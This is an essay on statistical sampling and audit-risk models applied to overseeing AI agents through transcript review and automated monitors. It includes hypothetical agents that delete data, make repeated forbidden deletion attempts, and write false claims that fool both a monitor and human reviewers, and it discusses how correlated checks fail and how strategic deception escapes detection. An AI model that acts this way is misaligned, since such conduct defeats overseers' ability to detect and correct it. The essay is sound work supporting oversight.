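Plotting the probability of acceptance against p gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the tolerable rate and then drop straight to zero, but only a complete and faultless inspection produces one. The curve for any sample slopes, so the designer chooses two points on it.

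The upper point is the acceptable quality level, a rate so low that the lot ought to pass. The producer's risk is the chance that such a lot fails anyway. The lower point is the lot tolerance, which auditors call the tolerable rate. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot that bad, and it corresponds to the auditor's risk of incorrect acceptance. *On Designing Single Sampling Inspection Plans* (Grubbs, 1949) shows how to find the smallest n and the matching c for two such points, for example when good lots should pass 95% of the time and bad ones should fail 90% of the time.

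Suppose the overseer tolerates violations in at most 1% of transcripts, and a well-run system has them in 0.2%. The overseer wants at most a 5% chance of passing a system that exceeds the limit, and at most a 5% chance of failing the well-run one. A zero-acceptance plan, in which one violation fails the system, limits the first risk (the consumer's risk) with the smallest sample. Since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05, that plan is (299, 0), meaning 299 transcripts with no violations allowed. But 0.998^299 is 0.55, so the well-run system fails 45% of the time, although its violation rate is a fifth of the limit.

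Allowing some violations makes the good system more likely to pass, but the staff must read more transcripts. With c = 3, they must read 773 transcripts to keep the consumer's risk at 5%, and the good system still fails about 7% of the time. With c = 4, they must read 913, and the good system fails 3.8% of the time. The smallest plan that satisfies both conditions is therefore (913, 4).

| True violation rate | Chance of passing under (299, 0) | Chance of passing under (913, 4) |
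|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.8% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 52% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

If the staff find three violations in 913 transcripts, the system passes. The overseer can report an estimated rate of 0.33% and an upper limit of 0.85%, but still has to deal with the three violations. If the staff catch only 80% of violations, a system with a true rate of 1% passes about 15% of the time, and they would have to read about 1,140 transcripts to bring that back down to 5%.

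Zero-acceptance plans are tempting for AI oversight because they need only small samples and because nobody wants to sign a document that permits four deletions. They suit violations so serious that a single case would stop the deployment anyway. For lesser violations, they mostly fail systems that were unlucky. A system needs a violation rate about 58 times below the tolerable one to have a 95% chance of passing, and a developer whose good system keeps failing will press for another try. Retries weaken the protection, since a system with a true rate of 1% has a 22% chance of passing (299, 0) at least once in five attempts.

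Dodge and his colleague Harry Romig designed plans that also cover what happens after a rejection. One family fixes the consumer's risk at a chosen lot tolerance. The other limits the average defect rate after inspection, assuming that inspectors examine every item in a rejected lot. ASTM, a standards organisation, explains that inspection removes only the defects in the sample from an accepted lot, but all the defects from a rejected one. Under a (299, 0) plan, the average defect rate after inspection is at most about 0.12%, whatever the incoming rate, because bad lots nearly always fail and get a full inspection.

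This guarantee works for actions that wait for approval, but not for records of what an agent has already done. If agents have proposed 3,000 code changes and none has taken effect, the overseer can read 299, release the batch if those are all clean, and otherwise have all 3,000 read. With last month's transcripts, finding a deletion doesn't undo it, and the staff would have to read all million if the month were rejected.

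### Rules for a series of lots

The main international standard for these plans is ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). Its third edition replaced the 1999 edition in January 2026. "By attributes" means that each item either passes or fails. The plans depend on an acceptance quality limit, which ISO describes as the highest acceptable average percentage of defective items. ISO intends the standard for records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured parts, so it could plausibly be applied to transcripts.

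The standard relies on switching rules to protect the consumer. Inspection starts at a normal level, is tightened if quality worsens, and may be reduced if quality stays good. Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* traces the standard back to the US military's MIL-STD-105. In the MIL-STD-105D version, as Brown and Rutemiller describe it, two rejections in any five consecutive lots trigger tightened inspection, usually with the same n and a lower c. Five acceptances in a row restore normal inspection, but if tightened inspection lasts for ten lots, sampling has to stop. Reduced inspection requires ten accepted lots in a row with few defects in total. The 2026 edition adds skip-lot inspection, which lets inspectors skip some randomly chosen lots from a producer with a consistently good record.

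Suppose the overseer treats each week's transcripts as a lot. Under the plan (299, 0), the good system, with a rate of 0.2%, has a 74% chance of failing in at least two of the first five weeks, so it would probably move to tightened inspection in that time. Under (913, 4), the chance is 1.3%. A system with a rate of 1% has a 95% chance of failing each week under either plan, so it would almost certainly move to tightened inspection within a few weeks.

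Without the switching rules, an ISO plan protects the overseer much less. If a developer applies a plan to a single release and reports that the model passed an ISO inspection, it has left out the part of the scheme that catches bad producers. Skip-lot inspection also seems a poor fit for AI systems that change often, because the good record that justified less frequent inspection may belong to a model no longer in use.

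### The lot and the process that made it

An overseer who has to tell customers about last month's deletions needs to know about a finite lot, the million transcripts, while one deciding whether to keep the agents running next month needs to know about the process that produced them. Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, called studies of a lot enumerative and studies of a process analytic. Reading every transcript answers the enumerative question, apart from errors in the reading, but leaves the analytic one open because conditions will change in ways no past sample covers.

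Deming quotes an airline's letter promising that nine aircraft would have 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service. After reading it, he began requiring experts to state in advance the range of stress a test would cover, and explaining that the results would hold only within that range. An AI audit could do the same by listing the tools, permissions, languages and kinds of user in the sampled transcripts.

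In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood proved that if a process produces defects independently at a constant rate, the number of defects in a random sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot. This seems to undermine acceptance sampling. If the overseer knows that the agents delete data in 0.02% of transcripts every month, the 999,000 unread transcripts will contain about 200 deletions on average, whether the sample of 1,000 had none or two. Using the sample to accept some months and reject others would be no better than choosing at random.

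Mood's result is consistent with the zero-findings bound, because the bound is for an overseer who doesn't know p. For that overseer, a clean sample is evidence of a low p, and therefore evidence about the unread transcripts. The result changes if p varies from lot to lot. The covariance between the sample count and the count in the remainder is then n(N − n) times the variance of p, so a sample with more violations suggests a worse remainder. Hald (1978), in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes*, reported that in his experience a model with a varying p described most real lots rather well.

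AI deployments probably vary more than factory lines do, since one faulty update can change an agent's behaviour overnight. If an update raised the deletion rate from 0.02% to 2%, a random sample of 1,000 would reveal the increase almost every time. Monthly sampling is useful mainly for detecting such jumps, and it adds little information about a rate the overseer already knows is stable.

Deming's all-or-none rule applies to the stable case and is based on cost. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) traces it to his book *Out of the Crisis*. Suppose inspecting an item costs k1 and missing a defect costs k2. Leaving an item uninspected then costs p × k2 on average, where p is the defect rate. If p is stable and known, the sample can't change this figure for the remaining items, so the cheapest policy is the same for each. The inspector should examine every item if p is above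 k1/k2 and none if it is below.

Suppose reading a transcript costs $20, a missed deletion costs $5,000, and a reviewer who finds one in time prevents the whole loss. The break-even rate is 0.4%, far above the actual rate of 0.02%, so the overseer should read nothing. If a missed deletion costs $1 million, the break-even rate is 0.002%, and the overseer should read all million transcripts, for $20 million a month. The argument is sound on its assumptions, but an overseer of AI can rarely be sure that the actual rate is stable, and usually starts sampling because nobody knows what it is.

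Manufacturers plot results over time on a control chart to find out whether a process is stable. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, held that a process is predictable only if its variation looks random. If weekly random samples of 1,000 transcripts contain four violations on average, the usual upper control limit is 4 + 3√4 = 10, so a week with 11 violations warrants an investigation. A week with six is within the limit, and engineers who rewrite the prompt after every such week may increase the variation.

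Deming applied the method to 150 truck drivers who had made 617 mistakes in a year, about four each. Chance alone would rarely give a driver 12 or more, but seven drivers had that many. He advised the company to check whether those drivers had harder routes or higher mileage before blaming them, and they had. A deployment that stands out on a chart may likewise have harder work than the others.

### What a lot is when the system changes

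ISO limits its standard to lots from one producer using one production process, and tells users with several processes to apply the standard to each one separately. For an AI system, the process includes the model version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tools and permissions, and the people who use it. A lot should contain only transcripts for which all of these stayed roughly the same.

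Suppose the developer replaced the model two thirds of the way through the month. Of the 1,000 clean transcripts, about 650 come from the old model and 350 from the new one. The limit of 0.3% still holds for the month as a whole, but the limit for the new model alone is 0.85%, and the new model will handle all of next month's traffic. An overseer who uses the monthly figure to approve further use is relying mostly on evidence about the old model.

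But a strict reader could restart the count after every edit to the prompt. If the developer changes the prompt daily, each day's lot has about 33 of the 1,000 readings and a limit of nearly 9%, and the evidence never accumulates. The overseer has to judge which changes to the system are small enough to ignore. No formula supports that judgment, so the audit report should state it. A sensible default is to start a new lot for a new model, a new tool or a wider permission, and to carry old evidence over after a wording change but still test a small fresh sample.

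The user base can change without any action by the developer. If a company gives its coding agent to the accounts department, the model and prompt may stay the same, but the requests are new, and the old sample could not have included them.

### Continuous review and repeated looks

Reviewers usually read transcripts one after another, and finishing all 913 seems wasteful when the first 100 contain ten violations. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets them stop early. After each transcript, the reviewer divides the probability of the results so far under the bad rate by their probability under the good rate, and stops when the ratio becomes very large or very small.

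With a good rate of 0.2%, a bad rate of 1% and a target of 5% for each risk, the test works on a running score that starts at zero:

- A violation adds ln(0.01/0.002) = 1.609.
- A clean transcript subtracts 0.00805, which is ln(0.998/0.99).
- The reviewers reject the system if the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944, and accept it if the score falls to −2.944.

The system passes if the first 366 transcripts are clean, and each violation adds about 200 to the number of clean transcripts required. It fails if two violations appear in the first 36 transcripts. On average, the reviewers read about 570 transcripts if the true rate is 0.2% and about 400 if it is 1%, compared with 913 under the fixed plan. If the rate is in between, such as 0.5%, they may need to read well over 913.

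Reviewers who stop early without such a test can't rely on the fixed-sample formulas. Suppose they plan to pass a system when the 95% upper limit on its violation rate falls to 1%. They read 299 transcripts, and if they find a violation they read on to 473, where one violation is allowed, then, if necessary, to 628, 773 and 913, where two, three and four are allowed. Each of these checks alone would pass a system with a true rate of 1% about 5% of the time. Together they pass it about 12% of the time, and further extensions raise the figure. The audit firms that doubled a sample after one deviation made a smaller version of this mistake.

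Reviewers can check the results as often as they like if the first violation ends the test. A system with a true violation rate of 1% still has only a 5% chance of producing no violations in its first 299 transcripts. The result becomes misleading if someone restarts the count after a violation and later reports the longest clean run. If the same system produced 100 violations over a year of reading, the chance that at least one of the runs between them lasted at least 299 transcripts would be over 99%.

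A confidence sequence is a newer tool for reviewers who plan to keep sampling indefinitely. It gives an upper limit on the true rate after every transcript, with at most a 5% chance that any of these limits is ever wrong. One way to build it is to average the probability of the results so far under many alternative rates, using weights chosen in advance, and divide that average by the probability of the same results under each candidate rate p. If p is the true rate, this ratio has an expected value of 1 at every step and at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The reviewers can therefore discard any p whose ratio reaches 20.

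The drawback is a higher limit. With equal weight on all violation rates from 0 to 100%, 1,000 clean transcripts give a limit of 0.99%, compared with 0.30% for a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. Putting all the weight on rates below 1% lowers the limit to 0.53%. In this simple form, the method assumes a constant violation rate, so reviewers should start a new sequence when a new lot begins.

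### Judgmental selections and very rare violations

These calculations do not apply to transcripts that a reviewer chose by judgment, because (1 − p)^n is the probability that a random sample of n transcripts contains no violations. If all the violations are in very long transcripts that reviewers avoid, for example, every sample they choose will be clean, whatever the true violation rate.

The error can also go the other way. If a reviewer could pick transcripts ten times as likely as average to contain a violation, 1,000 clean ones would support a limit of 0.03%, a tenth of the limit from a random sample. But selecting the transcripts doesn't establish that factor of ten. Deming wrote that an estimate from a judgment sample is worth "no more than the reputation of the man that signs the report". He was more favourable to judgment in analytic studies, where researchers compare two treatments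 on whatever patients or fields they have, as long as they assign the treatments at random.

The unit drawn at random must also be the unit the formula counts. If the staff draw users or deployments at random and read many transcripts from each, transcripts from the same user or deployment resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of transcripts drawn individually.

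For very rare violations, even a perfect random sample would be too large to read. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean transcripts. At 20 minutes each, that is a million hours, or more than 500 years of work for one full-time reviewer. The overseer's staff, at 1,000 transcripts a month, would need 250 years, and the model would have changed long before they finished. Sampling from a single month of a million transcripts doesn't help, because at that rate the month would contain one violation, and the staff would have to read 950,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding it.

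Software can check a billion responses if the violation is simple enough to recognise. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (*PosteriorBench*, 2026) generated 50 million responses from a small language model to each of 20 prompts, so that a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear about 500 times. They could label them all only because each response was at most 50 tokens long and a text-matching rule could identify the behaviour, such as a swear word or a Chinese character. They also tested ways to produce realistic examples of rare behaviours with less computation, but found none that was both efficient and faithful to what the model would do. If the behaviour appeared in none of the 50 million responses to a prompt, the upper limit on its probability would be about six in 100 million for that prompt only.

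## Detection-risk models and how they set the size of a sample

An overseer with no other evidence needs 59 clean random transcripts to keep the risk of incorrect acceptance below 5% at a tolerable rate of 5%. Most overseers have other evidence. Permission checks may block some dangerous actions, and a monitor (an automated classifier or language model that scores transcripts for possible violations) may scan every transcript. Financial auditors use a formula called the audit risk model to decide how much such checks can reduce the sample size.

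### The formula

In its shortest form, the model is:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the probability that a serious problem arises and gets past every check. Inherent risk is the probability that the problem would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the probability that the company's controls then fail to prevent it or catch it in time. Detection risk is the probability that the auditor's checks miss it too. The auditor can't change inherent risk or control risk for a period that is already over, but can lower detection risk by doing more work.

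An appendix to the PCAOB's sampling standard splits detection risk in two. Analytical procedures look for figures that don't fit together, such as sales that rise while shipments fall. Tests of details examine individual items, usually a sample of them. If AP and TD are the risks that each of these misses the problem, then:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD, and so TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

TD is the allowable risk of incorrect acceptance, and it determines the sample size. Suppose an auditor wants an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at 1, and thinks the controls and the analytical procedures would each miss the problem half the time. TD is then 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 20%. At a tolerable rate of 5%, the auditor needs a sample of 32 items with no failures, since 0.95^32 is just under 20%.

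The next table extends this calculation to the other combinations in the PCAOB's appendix. It shows how many clean random items the auditor needs for an audit risk of 5%, with inherent risk at 1 and a tolerable rate of 5%.

| Control risk | AP 10% | AP 30% | AP 50% | AP 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 30% | 0 | 12 | 22 | 35 |
| 50% | 0 | 22 | 32 | 45 |
| 100% | 14 | 35 | 45 | 59 |

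Where the table has a zero, the other factors already multiply to 5% or less, and the PCAOB notes that the auditor may not need a test of details. An AI overseer should be reluctant to skip reading transcripts on that basis, because reading them is one of the main ways to discover that the values given to the other factors were wrong.

If the controls and analytical procedures are worthless, the 32 clean items are the only evidence, and the audit risk is about 20% instead of 5%. The auditor has quadrupled the risk to avoid reading 27 transcripts, which saves $540 at $20 per transcript. That saving does not justify the added risk unless the credit rests on good evidence. Taking the credit is more tempting when the limit is strict, because it saves more. At a tolerable rate of one in 10,000, the same credit cuts the sample from about 30,000 transcripts to about 16,100 and saves roughly $277,000,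 but the risk still quadruples if the credit was unfounded.

### The factors in AI oversight

For an AI system, the serious problem might be a violation rate above the tolerable rate. Inherent risk then corresponds to the system's tendency to misbehave, control risk to the preventive safeguards, AP to automated monitoring, and TD to human review of a random sample.

Each factor is a probability about the whole problem, not about a single transcript. Suppose 5% of a million transcripts contain a violation and the monitor recognises half of them. It will flag about 25,000 violations, and an overseer who follows up the flags will notice the problem, so AP is close to zero even though the monitor misses half of the violations. But if the monitor cannot recognise this kind of violation, AP is close to 1. An AP of 50% therefore means there is roughly an even chance that the monitor cannot recognise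 whatever is wrong.

Inherent risk is hard to estimate for people who have only seen a system with its controls in place. Kinney (1984) gives the example of an airport's gun check in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*. If asked how many passengers would carry guns without the check, the staff would probably answer "How should I know?", because they have never seen the airport without it. Overseers of AI are better placed, since they can run copies of an agent in an isolated test environment with the safeguards switched off. A low violation rate in these tests justifies setting inherent risk below 1 if the tasks resemble real use and the agent behaves as it would in deployment. Neither condition is certain to hold, and OpenAI's simulated conversations underestimated the rate of one behaviour 21-fold. Without such tests, inherent risk should stay at 1.

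To justify a control risk below 1, testers should attempt the forbidden action by every route open to the agent, and configuration records should show that the safeguard was active in every deployment for the whole period. A count of blocked actions is weaker evidence. Kinney warns that employees in a badly run company may document catches that never happened. A permission system's log of 500 blocked deletions is probably genuine, but it doesn't record deletions by routes that the system doesn't cover. The log also shows that the agents keep trying to make forbidden deletions, which is a reason to raise the estimate of inherent risk.

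Evidence about the monitor should come from planted violations and from a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. The overseer also needs to know that the monitor ran on every transcript and that someone investigated the flags.

The value of TD follows from the sample size only if the sample was random and the reviewers recognised every violation they read. The PCAOB's formula treats non-sampling risk as negligible. If reviewers recognise 80% of violations, 32 clean transcripts give a TD of 27%, and the audit risk in the example rises from 5% to nearly 7%. The reviewers would need 40 clean transcripts to bring TD back to 20%.

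An overseer can also count one safeguard twice. Suppose testers run the agent with its permission checks on and estimate a 50% chance that it exceeds the tolerable rate. That figure already includes the effect of the checks. If the overseer enters it as inherent risk and multiplies by a control risk of 50%, the formula gives a sample of 32 clean transcripts when the right number is 45. Kinney feared that accountants would make this mistake when their standards began to list inherent risk as a separate factor.

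Human review does little to reduce audit risk when violations are rare. If the overseer tolerates one deletion in 10,000 transcripts, reading 1,000 transcripts and finding no deletions leaves a TD of about 90%. To reach an audit risk of 5%, the other three factors would have to multiply to about 5.5%. With inherent risk at 1, the safeguards and the monitor could each have at most about a 23% chance of failing, and the overseer would need strong evidence for both figures.

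### Subjective inputs

Accountants usually choose these percentages by judgment. AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (1992) suggests a control risk of 10% to 30% for substantial reliance on the controls, 20% to 70% for moderate reliance, and 60% to 100% for limited or no reliance. In its worked example, control risk is 30% and the analytical procedures have an 80% chance of failing, so the allowable risk is 21%. If the same auditor judged that the controls deserved moderate reliance, control risk could be set anywhere from 20% to 70%, and at a tolerable rate of 5% the sample could be anything from 23 to 48 clean items.

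*The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches* (Prinsloo, 2008) reviews several studies suggesting that auditors handle risk figures inconsistently. In a 1988 experiment by Daniel, the component risks that auditors supplied implied an audit risk of 1%, but their intuitive figure was 5%. Reimers, Wheeler and Dusenbury found in 1993 that auditors assessed control risk as lower, and agreed with each other less, when they used numbers than when they used words such as "medium". An overseer who asks an engineer for a percentage may therefore get a more optimistic answer than one who asks for a description.

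An error in an input produces an error in the result. If the auditor puts control risk at 30% when it is really 50%, an error Kinney uses as an example, an audit planned for a 5% risk has a risk of 8.3%.

Defenders reply that the formula is only an aid to planning. The PCAOB cautions that it doesn't include every factor, and the AICPA describes its output as a general indication. Kinney said he knew of no evidence that auditors who ignored the formula took larger samples. Auditors seem to act on their risk assessments. *Evidential Effort and Risk Assessment in Auditing* examined working papers from one of the four largest firms and found that preliminary assessments significantly affected the planned procedures.

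These replies justify using the formula to compare plans, but not publishing its result as a measured probability. The formula can show, for instance, whether a better monitor would save enough reading to be worth its cost. An overseer who reports an audit risk of 5% should list the inputs and the evidence for each, so that readers can substitute their own.

### Checks that fail together

Multiplying the factors is correct if each one is the probability that a check fails given that the problem exists and all earlier checks have failed. The PCAOB defines AP and TD this way. An auditor introduces error by estimating a check's chance of failing from its general record, which includes easy cases that an earlier check would have caught.

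Cushing and Loebbecke made this the central criticism of the model in 1983. As Prinsloo recounts, they argued that inherent risk, analytical procedures and tests of details all depend on the quality of the controls. For example, a common analytical procedure compares this year's figures with past trends, which works only if the past figures are right and nobody has adjusted this year's figures to match them. Both conditions are doubtful in a company with weak controls, so the procedure is least reliable when the controls have failed. Cushing and Loebbecke concluded that the formula could expose auditors to much more risk than they had accepted, and advised them to choose cautious values.

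One reply is that competent auditors already allow for the dependence between inherent risk and control risk. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000), Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler describe two firms with identical controls, one of which is inherently riskier. The auditor should assign that firm a higher control risk, because the same controls are more likely to let a serious error through. They found that auditors based later assessments on earlier ones. In *Research Summary 2*, Messier and Austen (2000) asked 124 senior auditors and managers to assess eight cases, and found that their judgments of the two risks rose and fell together.

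This shows that auditors adjust their figures, but not whether they adjust them by the right amount. Evidence from real audits is also less encouraging than evidence from experiments. In the audit files Waller studied in 1993, the two assessments were not significantly associated, though largely because auditors had usually set control risk at the maximum, probably to save time (details in Prinsloo).

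Another reply is to combine the factors that are hardest to separate. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, compares a financial institution that holds billions of dollars in securities with a manufacturer of concrete supports that weigh at least two tons each. The institution needs vaults and guards, which would be a waste of money for the manufacturer. Leslie therefore combines inherent risk and preventive controls into one prior probability that a serious error occurs, and treats only the controls that detect errors as a separate factor. This suits AI systems well because it is easier for an overseer to test an agent with its permissions in place than to estimate its tendencies and safeguards separately.

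Combining those factors doesn't address dependence between the monitor and the human reader, which is probably the more serious problem for AI. Both usually read the same transcript, much of it written by the agent. Suppose an agent writes that it has confirmed some customer records are duplicates, then deletes them. If it never checked, the same false claim can mislead both a language model acting as monitor and a tired human reviewer. A financial auditor who doubts a bank balance can ask the bank to confirm it, but a second reading of the transcript provides no independent evidence.

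Suppose a serious problem is equally likely to be plain or disguised, and the monitor and human review each miss 10% of plain problems and 90% of disguised ones. Each check misses 50% of problems overall, so multiplying the two rates gives a 25% chance that both fail. But the actual chance is 41%, the average of 1% for plain problems and 81% for disguised ones. Human review therefore misses 82% of the problems that got past the monitor, and this is the correct value for TD in the formula.

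An overseer can reduce the dependence by giving the two checks different evidence. The monitor could read the whole transcript while human reviewers compare the tool calls with the database's own record of deletions, without seeing the agent's explanation. If nobody has measured how often the two checks miss the same planted violations, the only safe assumption is that they fail together as often as the better check fails. The overseer then can't use the monitor to justify a smaller sample.

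The formula also omits deliberate deception. According to Prinsloo, Shibano objected in 1990 that it helps auditors find errors but does not account for an auditee who acts strategically. A procedure that finds mistakes well may still be poor at finding what a person or an agent has hidden.

### Problems that a check finds but nobody fixes

The multiplication covers only the case in which every check misses the problem. In 1989 Kinney argued that the product equals the true audit risk only if every initial rejection ends in error-free accounts. Aldersley replied that the other cases don't matter in practice, because auditors who find an error get it corrected, but he accepted that the calculation must change if later work depends on earlier results (Prinsloo).

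Kinney's objection seems stronger for AI systems, since engineers often can't be sure that a change to a prompt or a model has removed a behaviour. In the original example, control risk and AP are 50% and TD is 20%, so a serious problem gets past the safeguards, the monitor and the sample 5% of the time. It gets past the safeguards but triggers the monitor 25% of the time. If the developer's repair fails in one in five of those cases and the overseer approves the system without a new sample, the total risk rises by 5 percentage points to 10%.

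### The probability that a system which passed is bad

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system exceeds the tolerable rate, and that the checks together would miss this 20% of the time. Multiplying the two gives an audit risk of 10%, which is the joint probability that the system exceeds the tolerable rate and passes. Once the system has passed, the overseer needs the posterior probability, which is the chance that it exceeds the rate given that it passed.

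Imagine 1,000 such systems. Of the 500 bad ones, 100 pass. If all 500 good ones pass too, 600 systems pass in total, and 100 of those are bad, or about 17%. In general, with a prior probability π that the system is bad and a combined miss rate m:

posterior = πm / (πm + 1 − π)

The gap between the joint risk and the posterior grows with the prior probability of a serious error. In Leslie's examples, the checks together miss a serious error 3% of the time. With a prior of 25%, the joint risk is 0.75% and the posterior is 0.99%. With a prior of 75%, the joint risk is 2.25% and the posterior is 8.26%.

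Accountants regard setting inherent risk at 1 as the cautious choice. If an auditor treats that 1 as a prior probability, they are already certain that the error exists, and no clean result can reduce the posterior below 100%. The 5% in the original example is therefore the probability that the checks would miss a serious error if there were one, not the probability that the accounts are wrong.

The Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants recommended the posterior formula in 1980, while auditors in the US and UK used the simple product. Woodhead (1992) still took this division as his starting point in *Audit Risk Modelling*. The choice of formula greatly affects sample size. The table assumes a 50% chance that any safeguard outside the prior fails, a 50% chance that the monitor fails, a target of 5% and a tolerable rate of 5%.

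| Prior probability of a serious problem | Clean transcripts for a 5% joint risk | Clean transcripts for a 5% posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | 9 |
| 50% | 18 | 31 |
| 75% | 26 | 52 |
| 90% | 30 | 74 |

Kinney accepts Leslie's point but corrects the formula because good systems sometimes fail too. The fewer good systems pass, the larger the share of bad ones among those that do. If a good system passes with probability g, the last part of the formula becomes g(1 − π). The acceptance plan (299, 0) passes a system with a 1% violation rate 5% of the time and one with a 0.2% rate 55% of the time. If the two systems are equally likely, one that passes has about an 8% chance of being the bad one. That chance falls to about 5% under the plan (913, 4), which passes the good system 96% of the time. The larger plan therefore also makes a pass more informative, although both plans have the same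 consumer's risk.

### The Bayesian alternative and its cost

These formulas still assume that the violation rate is either zero or exactly at the limit. In a full Bayesian treatment, the overseer assigns a probability to every possible rate and revises those probabilities after each piece of evidence. The posterior risk is then the total probability assigned to rates above the limit.

Leslie shows how much the starting probabilities can matter, using an example in which a sample of 115 clean items tests for an error rate of 3% and the prior chance that the rate is too high is 75%. The two-point formula, which assumes the rate is either 3% or zero, gives a posterior risk of 8%. If the prior probability is instead spread over rates from zero to 5.4% and is greatest near the limit, the posterior risk is 25%, because a clean sample does little to distinguish rates just below the limit from rates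 just above it. Kinney doubts that such refinements would greatly change relative sample sizes, and suspects that imprecise inputs matter more. An overseer who expects systems to have error rates close to the limit should side with Leslie, because the two-point formula leaves out the rates that are hardest to tell apart.

Leslie also suggests expressing credit for other checks as an imaginary sample. At a tolerable rate of 5%, two checks that each have a 50% chance of failing reduce the required sample from 59 clean transcripts to 32, so they are worth 27 transcripts. At a tolerable rate of one in 10,000, the same checks are worth about 13,900. An overseer who would not consider the monitor's record equal to 13,900 clean readings has probably given it too much credit.

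The Bayesian approach needs a prior that readers may not share, and it requires auditors to read more where problems are likely. Leslie expected partners at accounting firms to resist it because they would have to do more work than competitors using the simpler formula. AI auditors competing for developers' business would face the same pressure, so a regulator or standards body would have to set any common rule about priors. An audit report can ease disagreement over the prior by giving the posterior for several priors.

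Auditors usually take a small sample and extend it only if errors appear. When a serious problem is more likely than not, Leslie proposes extending the small sample if no errors appear, because a clean result would contradict what the auditor expected. Kinney thinks an auditor in that position would stop testing whether the account is acceptable and estimate how large the error is. Estimation is often the better use of the sample for an AI system with a history of violations, because the overseer needs the violation rate to decide which permissions to remove.

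## How judgmental selection fails, and where it does better

The sample sizes in the audit risk model are valid only if the items were selected at random. In the 1920s, many statisticians didn't think randomness mattered much. A commission of the International Statistical Institute reported in 1926 that investigators could either draw units at random or deliberately pick groups that together resembled the population, and that each method had advantages and defects. The deliberate method, called purposive selection, is a careful form of judgmental selection. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued that random selection was better. His main example was a sample from the Italian census.

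### Matching the averages one knows

Italy's statistical office was about to destroy the original sheets of its 1921 census and wanted to keep about 15% of them for future research. The statisticians Gini and Galvani, who had to choose the sample, thought the country's 8,354 communes were too numerous for purposive selection, so they selected from its 214 districts instead. They chose 29 districts whose averages on seven characteristics, including the birth rate, were together close to the national averages.

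The seven averages matched well, but the averages of characteristics that Gini and Galvani had not used were often wrong. The distributions were even less accurate, including those of the seven characteristics they had matched.

They had considered a random draw and rejected it, because they calculated that 29 random districts had only about an 8% chance of coming close to the true average income. Neyman replied that the odds were poor because they had chosen whole districts as the unit. The districts had between 30,000 and about a million inhabitants, so the sample contained a great many people but only 29 units. He compared this to staking £100 on a single bet, whereas a gambler who makes a hundred £1 bets can be fairly sure of not winning or losing more than £15 or £20. An AI overseer who picks three of 20 deployments and reads every transcript in them has the same problem, because the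 sample contains only three units, however many transcripts they include.

Purposive selection also relies on an assumption about how characteristics are related. Gini and Galvani's estimates were sound only if the characteristic of interest had a straight-line relationship with the ones they had matched. Neyman plotted average income against the birth rate for the Italian districts, and the line was far from straight. He then invented four small populations in which the relationship was increasingly curved. For one of his samples, the error of the purposive estimate grew from 0.14 to 2.00 as the curvature increased, while an estimate that treated each group of similar districts separately was off by 0.08 every time.

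The overseer's transcripts average 100 actions. A sample of only transcripts with about 100 actions would match that average but contain none of the very long runs, where an agent has the most opportunities to do damage. Langel and Tillé (2011) report in *Corrado Gini, a pioneer in balanced sampling and inequality theory* that the statistician Frank Yates made a similar criticism of purposive samples. Investigators who try to match an average tend to pick units close to it, so the sample varies less than the population does. Neyman suspected the same fault in a survey of Bulgarian farming, whose organisers had favoured villages that looked like their region as a whole.

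Neyman had advised a Polish institute to sample at random within groups. The institute divided the country into 113 strata and drew 1,621 of 123,383 small units, which averaged about 250 people each. He couldn't yet check the results against a census, but he could calculate that errors in actuarial figures based on the sample would exceed 4.5% only one time in a hundred. Even if the sample had turned out badly, he wrote, the advice would have been justified, because the size of the likely error was known beforehand. A purposive sample may be excellent, but he attributed that to the investigator's intuition and good luck.

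Galvani later accepted this view, writing in 1951 that a purposive sample could represent only the characteristics used to select it, and that random methods were preferable. Statisticians have since found ways to match known averages without giving up randomness. Yates's method was to draw a random sample, then draw further random units one at a time, swapping each one in if it brought the sample closer to the known averages. *Sample survey theory and methods* describes modern balanced sampling as combining the advantages of random and purposive sampling. An overseer who knows the length, tools and deployment of every transcript can use this knowledge to improve a random sample without picking transcripts by hand.

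### Haphazard selection in practice

Gini and Galvani followed a rule, whereas a haphazard selector has none and is supposed to pick items without regard to their size, shape or position. Hall, Herron and colleagues (2001), in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size to mitigate the influence of population*, tested whether people can do this by asking 142 participants to pick haphazard samples from two simulated populations, one of items in inventory bins and the other of vouchers. The participants picked certain items too often. In their own account, Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 22* (2001), the researchers name size and location as the features that influenced the choices.

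Some experts had recommended doubling the size of haphazard samples to compensate. Larger samples slightly reduced the over-representation in one of the two populations, but made no statistically significant difference in the other. The participants were final-year accounting students. Experienced auditors might do better, but the researchers suspected that people can't ignore what they see.

People who pick from a list have similar trouble. *Haphazard Sampling* (2013) summarises three later experiments in which researchers compared haphazard selections from accounting lists with random ones and found several differences. The researchers had predicted that selectors would try to save effort and vary the sample, and would respond to how the entries looked.

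All of these tendencies would affect someone scrolling through a transcript log. A reviewer trying to save effort would avoid long transcripts. One who wants variety, and so never opens a second transcript from the same user, will see at most one case from a burst of 40 similar failures by that user's agent. A log viewer that marks crashed runs in red will draw reviewers to crashes, but an agent that deletes the wrong table may finish its task without an error message.

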